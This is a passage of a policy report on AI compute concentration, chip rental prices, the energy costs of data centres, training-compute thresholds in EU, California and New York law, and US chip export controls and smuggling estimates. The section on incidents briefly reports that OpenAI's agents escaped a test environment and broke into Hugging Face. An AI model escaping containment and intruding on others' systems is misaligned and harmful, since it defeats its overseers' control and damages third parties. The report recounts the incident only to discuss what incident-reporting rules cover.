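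Newer figures are similar. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to find that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two studies use different methods, so the small drop in the American share is not evidence that compute is spreading. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* cites an IEA figure that Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together receive less than 4% of new capacity across data centres of every kind.

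Ownership has also become more concentrated, as the rising share of the five largest American owners showed, but use is more spread out. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The total is about 6 million, or somewhat under 40% of the chips then working if installation took three months. Some of the rest run other companies' models, including open-weight ones, and some select advertisements and posts on social media.

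The leading developers' share of compute is growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic agreed to rent all of a 300,000-H100-equivalent data centre and part of a second one from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. American academics rely on much less. Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource in 2026, and CNAS calculates that large technology companies are investing about $23,000 for every dollar of that funding.

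### Why more supply has not lowered rents

In the short run, the number of new chips depends on factories planned years ago. If demand suddenly grows, manufacturers cannot make many more chips, so customers bid up the price of the existing ones. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, largely because of demand for AI that writes software. A company growing that fast can pay more for an hour of compute than a university.

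The largest AI developers can take most of the growth in computing power while everyone else still gets more. Suppose the five leading developers use 40 of the world's 100 units of compute, and in a year the world total triples while theirs quadruples. They then use 160 of 300 units, having taken 120 of the 200 new ones, and everyone else's compute has grown from 60 units to 140. The others may pay more for it, because they are bidding against the five.

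Better efficiency has not reduced demand. The IEA estimates that better software and hardware have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. People responded by giving AI more and harder tasks. Video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text answer.

Demand was probably the main reason rents rose. H100 list prices fell in 2025, when the world's stock of compute tripled, and rose in 2026 as demand for agents grew rapidly. Tunguz found that jumps in B200 rents tended to coincide with major model launches, though there have been few such launches. Memory was also becoming more expensive during the same months, so higher production costs may have contributed to the rise.

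The same reasoning suggests that rents could fall quickly. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud companies were on course by the third quarter of 2026 to be investing more than their operations brought in. They therefore increasingly depend on outside investors to keep building. If those investors lost confidence while the new chip factories were opening, manufacturers could again have more capacity than their customers needed.

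### Electricity and poorer countries

A government that wants its own chips also has to find power for them. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* compares what a 1,024-chip cluster would emit in several countries if it ran at full load in an inefficient building. In Bangladesh, where power stations burn mainly gas and coal, it would emit about 14,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The figure is about 13,800 tonnes in India, 9,600 in the United Arab Emirates, 2,000 in Kenya, which has a large supply of geothermal and other clean power, and 400 in Sweden. A Bangladeshi university that rented chips in Sweden would therefore avoid most of the emissions, but it would depend on a foreign provider.

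Evaporative cooling would also use about two and a half times as much water in the Emirates as in Kenya. Immersing the servers in liquid would cut the Emirati figure from about 34 million litres a year to less than 0.6 million. The paper calls the water figures alarming for such dry countries, but it also equates the 34 million litres with the needs of 940 people, so a cluster of this size would hardly affect a national water supply. Much larger projects would strain it, such as the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, with up to 2.5 million chips.

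The paper concludes that no country can at the same time maximize control over its AI, minimize environmental damage and keep water and power affordable for its citizens. Its four cases do not establish this. Kenya does well on emissions and water but badly on control because it has few chips, and a shortage of money would explain the lack of chips just as well as an environmental limit.

Its argument about electricity is stronger. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and a megawatt that runs GPUs is unavailable to homes, clinics and farms. The paper cites a $300 million American investment in African data centres that created 31 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs. The IEA points out, however, that a large, steady customer can lower average prices where the grid has spare generating capacity, because more users share its fixed costs. Where supply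 is tight, as it is in many poorer countries, the same customer can push prices up.

Poorer countries also compete with data centres for equipment. A utility buying a gas turbine for a growing city joins the same queue as American developers. In mid-2026, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) reported that high prices and supply disruptions were reducing electricity use in some price-sensitive markets, while American consumption kept growing, partly because of data centres. AI did not cause the price shock, but companies that can earn billions from AI can keep buying power at prices that force poorer customers to cut back.

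### More, cheaper or more widely held

Compute could become abundant in three ways: there could be more of it in total, it could become cheaper, or more parties could hold it. Since 2024 these changes have not happened together, although people who speak of abundance often assume that they do.

Total compute has clearly grown, and the estimates would have to be wrong by much more than their stated margins for this to be false. Whether compute has become cheaper depends on the customer. A company that buys the latest hardware gets more operations per dollar than it did a few years ago, and so does someone renting an old chip, but a customer who rents the same H100 as last year now generally pays more. Ownership matters most for oversight, and a few American companies own a growing share of compute. Many other organisations use more compute than before, but they mostly rent it from large owners.

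So far, growth in supply has not added many large owners for regulators to watch. But if demand collapsed, struggling cloud companies might sell used chips cheaply to thousands of buyers, and regulators would have to track many new owners within a year or two.

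## Do legal limits based on training compute still catch the most capable models?

With a training-compute threshold, regulators don't have to track every chip owner, because each developer adds up its own training FLOP to see whether the law applies. Lawmakers set thresholds that only a few rich companies could reach, expecting those companies to build the most capable models. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, were trained with less compute than the threshold in California's law.

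### The laws in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it. The EU can also raise or lower the threshold (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

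California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which a developer adapts a model and rewards it for good answers. Most duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

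Legislators narrowed SB 53 before they passed it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue test above the original $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department recommends changes each year, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. The bill also set up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing, so California adopted a compute threshold and a plan for wider access in the same law.

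New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators first passed had training-cost thresholds as well as FLOP thresholds, set at about $100 million and, for some smaller models, $5 million, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact a law of this kind, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. The reporting deadlines in this table come from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

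| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Further test | None, and the Commission can add smaller models | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity | Depends on severity | 72 hours |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

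### What it costs to reach a threshold

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^25 takes about 7 million. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the runs cost about $140 million and $14 million.

Rents in 2026 were mostly higher than that. The table shows the same calculation with the prices given earlier for Runpod, Amazon and the B200 spot market. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

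| Chip and hourly rent | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at an assumed $2.00 | $14 million | $140 million |
| H100 at $3.99 (Runpod, October 2026) | $28 million | $280 million |
| H100 at $5.97 (Amazon, October 2026) | $42 million | $420 million |
| B200 at $4.95 (spot market, spring 2026) | $15 million | $150 million |

These figures cover only the final training run, not staff, data or the many experiments before it. Even so, giant companies are no longer the only ones that can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. At Runpod's price, it would use almost all of the $30 million that Congress approved for the National AI Research Resource in 2026. A cluster of 1,024 H100s could complete it in a little over nine months, but would need almost eight years for 10^26 FLOP.

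The European and Californian laws count operations regardless of how many bits each one handles, whereas the measure of chip power in US export rules multiplies operations by bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a developer that trains with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can reach a threshold at about half the cost in the table.

Cheaper compute would push more models over a FLOP threshold, because developers could afford larger runs, but it would also allow stronger models to stay under a threshold set in dollars. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as Reason Foundation describes it, would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. At $3.99 an hour, $5 million buys about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s. If rental prices halved, it would buy twice as many.

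California's revenue test has a similar weakness. If 10^26 FLOP became affordable to a company with little revenue, that company could train a frontier model and avoid most of the duties. Few such companies can pay $150 million or more for a training run today, but a well-funded start-up could.

### How fast better algorithms undercut the line

A fixed FLOP threshold becomes less effective at catching capable models mainly because algorithms become more efficient, so developers can stay below the threshold when training models as capable as those that once had to exceed it.

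Estimates differ widely on how quickly the compute needed for a given AI capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, combined many AI tests into a single scale so that models could be compared even if they had never taken the same test. It estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, on models from 2012 to 2023, had put the rate at about threefold. MIRI, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fitted a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with less compute than any earlier model.

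The next table applies each rate to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

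At the sixfold rate, a run that costs $280 million at Runpod's current price would cost about $8 million two years later, even if rental prices did not fall. The 1,024-chip cluster could then finish it in under three months.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that MIRI's higher figures depend on a few models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected the result to match earlier work if those models were excluded. That makes 60-fold a poor estimate of how fast the best methods improve. It could still be relevant to a compute threshold, because the commenter accepted that rivals soon match a wasteful model with far less compute. If a regulator bases the threshold on the compute used to train the wasteful model, the rivals'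 equally capable models will fall below it.

Efficiency gains may also be smaller for developers with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed well-known improvements one at a time from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. These experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and a survey of other improvements added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The largest contribution came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

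The rates in the table may therefore be too high for someone training a small model from scratch. But the experiments used models far smaller than any near a legal threshold, so they are weaker evidence about a developer that cuts its compute from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Even at 10^25 FLOP, the transformer's advantage is very large.

### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how cheaper training can help small developers while large ones keep their lead. It describes training as two conversions. Hardware turns an investment of *i* dollars into a budget of *b* operations, so *b* = *f_h*(*i*). Algorithms turn that budget into a model with performance *p*, so *p* = *f_a*(*b*). Together, *p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)), so performance per dollar rises when either the chips or the algorithms improve.

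This lowers the cost of a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and developers with the most money benefit from it too.

Suppose a company spends $300 million on a training run and a university spends $3 million. At $3.99 an hour for an H100, the company gets slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and the university slightly more than 10^24. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and neither changes its spending, the university will match the company's first model after about 2.6 years. By then the company can train a model that would have taken a hundred times as much compute at the start. The university stays far below California's compute threshold, which the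 company exceeds throughout, even when the university's model is as capable as the one the state originally wanted to oversee.

The delay equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. With a threefold gain it would be 4.2 years, and with a 16-fold gain about 1.7. If the company spends more each year, it will be further ahead of the university at any given moment, but the university will reach the company's old level just as soon. Secrecy could lengthen the delay, because the example assumes the university learns of each improvement when the company does. Releasing the model's weights openly could remove the delay, since the university would no longer have to train the model.

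Regulating only the largest developers is a reasonable way to find new dangers early. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of developers that spend the most on compute, and they see the delay before others catch up as time to prepare. For instance, a company whose model can find software flaws could help fix them before weaker models can exploit them. In biotechnology, though, attackers may keep the advantage even if defenders have better models. In that case, a threshold gives a government some warning but does not stop others from gaining the ability.

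The largest developers' advantage would shrink on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, once a classifier reads almost every handwritten digit correctly, more spending barely improves it, and smaller developers catch up. If some dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, the largest developers will not stay ahead in it for long.

### Would a cap on compute slow the algorithms?

A government might try to protect its threshold by slowing efficiency improvements, for example by capping how much compute researchers can use. Peter Barnett of MIRI tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 innovations used in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each one.

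Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied would have been possible under either of two very strict caps, one equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the other set at eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among the innovations that took substantial compute, the amount needed had been doubling each year, so caps might slow progress more in future.

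The count treats each innovation as equal, although a few may produce most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that researchers under a cap might invent a method whose main advantage appears only in large runs and never discover how good it is. The cap could then slow progress more than Barnett's total implies. Even so, many useful ideas need no more hardware than a well-equipped university department has, and every training-compute threshold in force is far too high to cover work on that scale.

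### Capable models below the line

The best evidence so far that a compute threshold can miss frontier models comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and had access to the company's records. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

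His figure covers the same stages of training as SB 53. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed the figure includes the reinforcement learning after initial training, so omitting the later stages does not explain the low total.

Anthropic may still be subject to SB 53 despite the disclosure. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the disclosure says "most", so the company's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more compute. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the law would not require a release report for a Claude model below that threshold, however capable. Anthropic could publish one voluntarily, but a less careful developer might not.

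Europe's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower than California's, so it is more likely to catch these models. Kaplan said many of them used "considerably less" than 10^26 but did not publish a figure for each one. His phrase could mean 5 × 10^25, which is above Europe's threshold, or 5 × 10^24, which is below it. The Commission could still designate a capable model below 10^25, so the European law depends less on the exact number than California's does.

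The news also worried people who want an international agreement to slow AI development. backslashN discussed a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances and governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumes, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause would have to be shorter. Nesov was less pessimistic, because the risk depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. He supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take 10^26 FLOP, a very large run to hide.

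### Many more models above the line

The same thresholds could also cover far more models than regulators planned for. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two with more than 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81) by the end of 2028. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true number if their assumptions are right.

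The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, projected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assigns 40% of this to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Those proportions were heavily skewed towards large models, and in 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of all training compute in the dataset. The forecast is also sensitive to the share of each year's compute that goes into the largest run, because a smaller share leaves more for other models near the frontier.

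Regulators could oversee more or fewer models than forecast. Some Chinese developers may never offer their models in Europe, and the AI Act may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose AI, but companies that substantially modify someone else's model could also take on legal duties. The forecast also relies on outside estimates of training compute, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies, fewer models will cross each threshold than Kumar and Manning expected.

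Their forecast and Anthropic's disclosure are compatible. Developers differ in how efficiently they use compute, so a threshold can cover a growing number of ordinary models while missing some of the best. A regulator with a small staff could be reading reports on dozens of mediocre models from inefficient developers, while an efficient developer with a more capable model would not have to file one.

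### Incidents that a different number would not have caught

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the state should have adopted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

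The threshold for reporting incidents is separate from the compute threshold. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and a break-in at another company's website may cause neither. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would cover more models without changing which incidents their developers have to report. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

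California is now considering changes that rely less on compute. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and after release. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not yet law. Standards for every developer would cover models below the 10^26 threshold, but they would also burden the small companies that the threshold and revenue test were meant to spare.

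### Is a rough filter good enough?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform older, larger ones, and developers can improve a finished model by letting it do more computation for each answer. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a particular scale. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted them to adjust the limits over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

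In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk but still recommended it as a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's training FLOP before training starts, but can't test the model's abilities until it exists. Compute is also easy to calculate and hard to reduce without making the model worse. They argued that regulators should use a compute threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what a developer must do about the risks.

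Much of Hooker's criticism applies to laws that treat training compute as a measure of danger. The AI Act is closer to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. SB 53 also uses compute to select models for scrutiny, but California has no comparable way to add a capable model below its threshold.

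A filter can select some harmless models without much damage, because a regulator can examine them and move on. Missing a dangerous model is much worse. Anthropic's disclosure therefore weakens the case for a filter at 10^26 more than Kumar and Manning's forecast does. The assumption that a frontier model must use frontier amounts of compute was reasonable when Heim and Koessler wrote, but it now needs a much wider margin of error.

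### Lowering, raising or tying the line to the frontier

A government could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, to keep covering the same level of capability. California could start by adopting the European threshold. But if algorithms improve sixfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. At Runpod's current price, a training run of that smallest size costs about $1.3 million. Many universities and small companies could pay for one, so the law would have to cover them all to keep its original purpose.

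The EU agreed on its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If efficiency had improved threefold every year since then, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained at that threshold in 2023 with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $1 million at Runpod's price. At the sixfold rate, it would cost about $130,000. There is evidence that small runs gain less from new methods, so the $130,000 estimate may be too low, but a small company could afford even $1 million. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

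Raising the threshold as compute gets cheaper would keep the number of covered models manageable and small developers exempt. But this works only if the most advanced models at any given time are the only dangerous ones. A model that can help someone design a biological weapon does not become safer when newer models can do something worse.

Regulators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast was that it would catch 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35, so regulators' workload would stay fairly stable. A fixed threshold would catch more new models every year.

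The drawback of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run is that one developer could move it for everybody. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would cover models above 5 × 10^25. If a company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and the rule would no longer cover the previous largest model. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large model might use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 1.5 × 10^26, more compute than most of the Claude models released in 2026 used. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because a rival's announcement could change their duties during training.

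A workable legal limit would combine a fixed compute threshold with a power to add capable models that fall below it. The threshold would cover large training runs before they finish, and test results could justify adding efficient models after training. A few companies are also discussing limits based on measured performance, such as how well a model predicts text, which would track ability more directly than training compute does.

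Regulators would still have to check the developer's arithmetic. Nesov, who follows the economics of AI hardware closely, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one family of Claude models. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware behind it. An outsider who can be that far off cannot reliably tell whether a model is above a threshold. Cloud providers and other owners of the chips would have better information, but CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers too.

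## Do export controls on chips still work, and what do they cost other countries?

Export controls apply to the chips themselves, so they act earlier than training-compute thresholds, which rely on developers to add up their own FLOP. The United States can impose these controls because American companies design most advanced AI chips and the factories that make them use American technology. For four years it aimed the controls mainly at China. Since November 2026, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have also needed American permission to buy the most powerful chips, because the US government believes too many chips sold there end up in China.

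### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first export controls on whole classes of AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. BIS said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make them, so the rules also cover chipmaking equipment.

The rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The 2023 rules restrict chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker ones.

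Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed within the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of one of them, the H20, before BIS began requiring a licence to export it in April 2025. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts those imports as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, and China then limited H20 imports.

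In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to set up one licensing system for the whole world, the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers: close allies could buy freely, arms-embargoed countries stayed cut off, and most other countries faced caps on how much compute they could import. The rule left Kenya off the list of countries with open access. American companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters were then unsure which of the older guidance written into the rule still applied.

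The administration next loosened the controls on China. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an H100 with more memory, to Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for certain chips for China case by case, where it had previously expected to refuse them. On 31 May 2026, however, BIS guidance confirmed that a seller needs a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close.

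The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026, days after reports about ties between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of smuggling. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Following an executive order, US documents now use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for AI, so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip. BIS used a procedure that let it skip the usual advance comment period, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

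The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and, for the first time, limits how much computing power data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies. It also adds the licence requirement for the five countries.

### A licence for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as one reason for choosing the five countries. Diversion means that a chip sold lawfully to one customer ends up with another who could not have bought it. A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips to any of the five countries, re-export them there from elsewhere, or transfer them within one of those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

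The four Southeast Asian countries all appear in smuggling investigations or in trade data that analysts find suspicious. Brazil fits this pattern less well. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) found no explanation in the rule and suggests that the most likely one is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, which it links to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. If that is right, BIS listed Brazil because of its future customers rather than because chips had already gone missing.

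The licence requirement does not apply to chips for a company if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. If Microsoft and a Malaysian start-up each ordered 5,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for data centres in the same Malaysian city, Microsoft's supplier would file a report and ship the chips. The start-up's supplier would have to apply for a licence and wait for a decision from BIS, which could refuse.

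All five countries can therefore still host large amounts of compute and rent it from American owners, but their own companies, universities and governments will find it harder to own any. The exemption protects American companies' lead over local competitors in those markets, whether or not BIS intended that. President Lula's hope that Brazil will build its own AI also becomes harder to fulfil, because a Brazilian public cluster would need a foreign government's approval.

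The security argument for the exemption is that a large American cloud company has a lot to lose from a smuggling case, and US authorities can inspect its records and prosecute its managers. But nationality is an imperfect guide to risk. US prosecutors have charged employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, over about $2.5 billion of servers allegedly bound for China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that they believe the largest source of re-exported chips is the United States itself, though they give no figures. If they are right, a licence for five other countries does not cover the main route.

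For most of the world, the November rule is less restrictive than the Diffusion Rule it replaced, which would have capped imports by well over a hundred countries. A Kenyan company, for example, now needs no licence. But under a cap, a Malaysian company would at least have known how many chips its country could expect. That number now depends on officials in Washington, who decide one application at a time.

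### How governments and companies reacted

None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly refused to cooperate. Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for moving American goods to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect operations and investment, and analysts there warned that it could hurt both (CNA, 2026, *US AI chip export curbs*). Malaysia had already started checking with customs officials whether imported chips had left the country.

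The five governments had reason to be polite. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. Such threats may lead to more inspections than the licences do, because Thai and Malaysian officials can visit data centres in their own countries, while BIS has few staff abroad. But these governments are being asked to spend money enforcing an American rule that mainly benefits the United States.

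Companies reacted faster than governments. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The Asia-Pacific head of Digital Realty, an American operator, was calmer and pointed out that the rule was still interim.

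SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That total is a poor measure of what the licence costs the five countries. Some of the business probably had Chinese customers, and the rule was meant to stop such business. The total also doesn't separate the effects of the licence from those of the limits on renting. A better measure would be how many local companies apply for licences, how long they wait and how many BIS turns down, but after less than three weeks nobody has those numbers.

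A lot of investment is at risk if the delays last. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone. For comparison, the AI-oriented data centres that researchers could identify worldwide had a combined capacity of 13.8 gigawatts in 2024.

### How many restricted chips reached China?

Analysts have to infer the number of smuggled chips from court cases, press investigations and trade records. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, these chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year and 6% of its capacity for running models.

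Epoch AI made a larger estimate that runs through 2025. It listed every publicly alleged case of chips disappearing or being sent to China. The cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers in China and the amounts they handled, gave about 700,000. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

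The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that 10% to 80% of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Even the known cases are uncertain. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the total for Epoch AI's list of alleged cases falls from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

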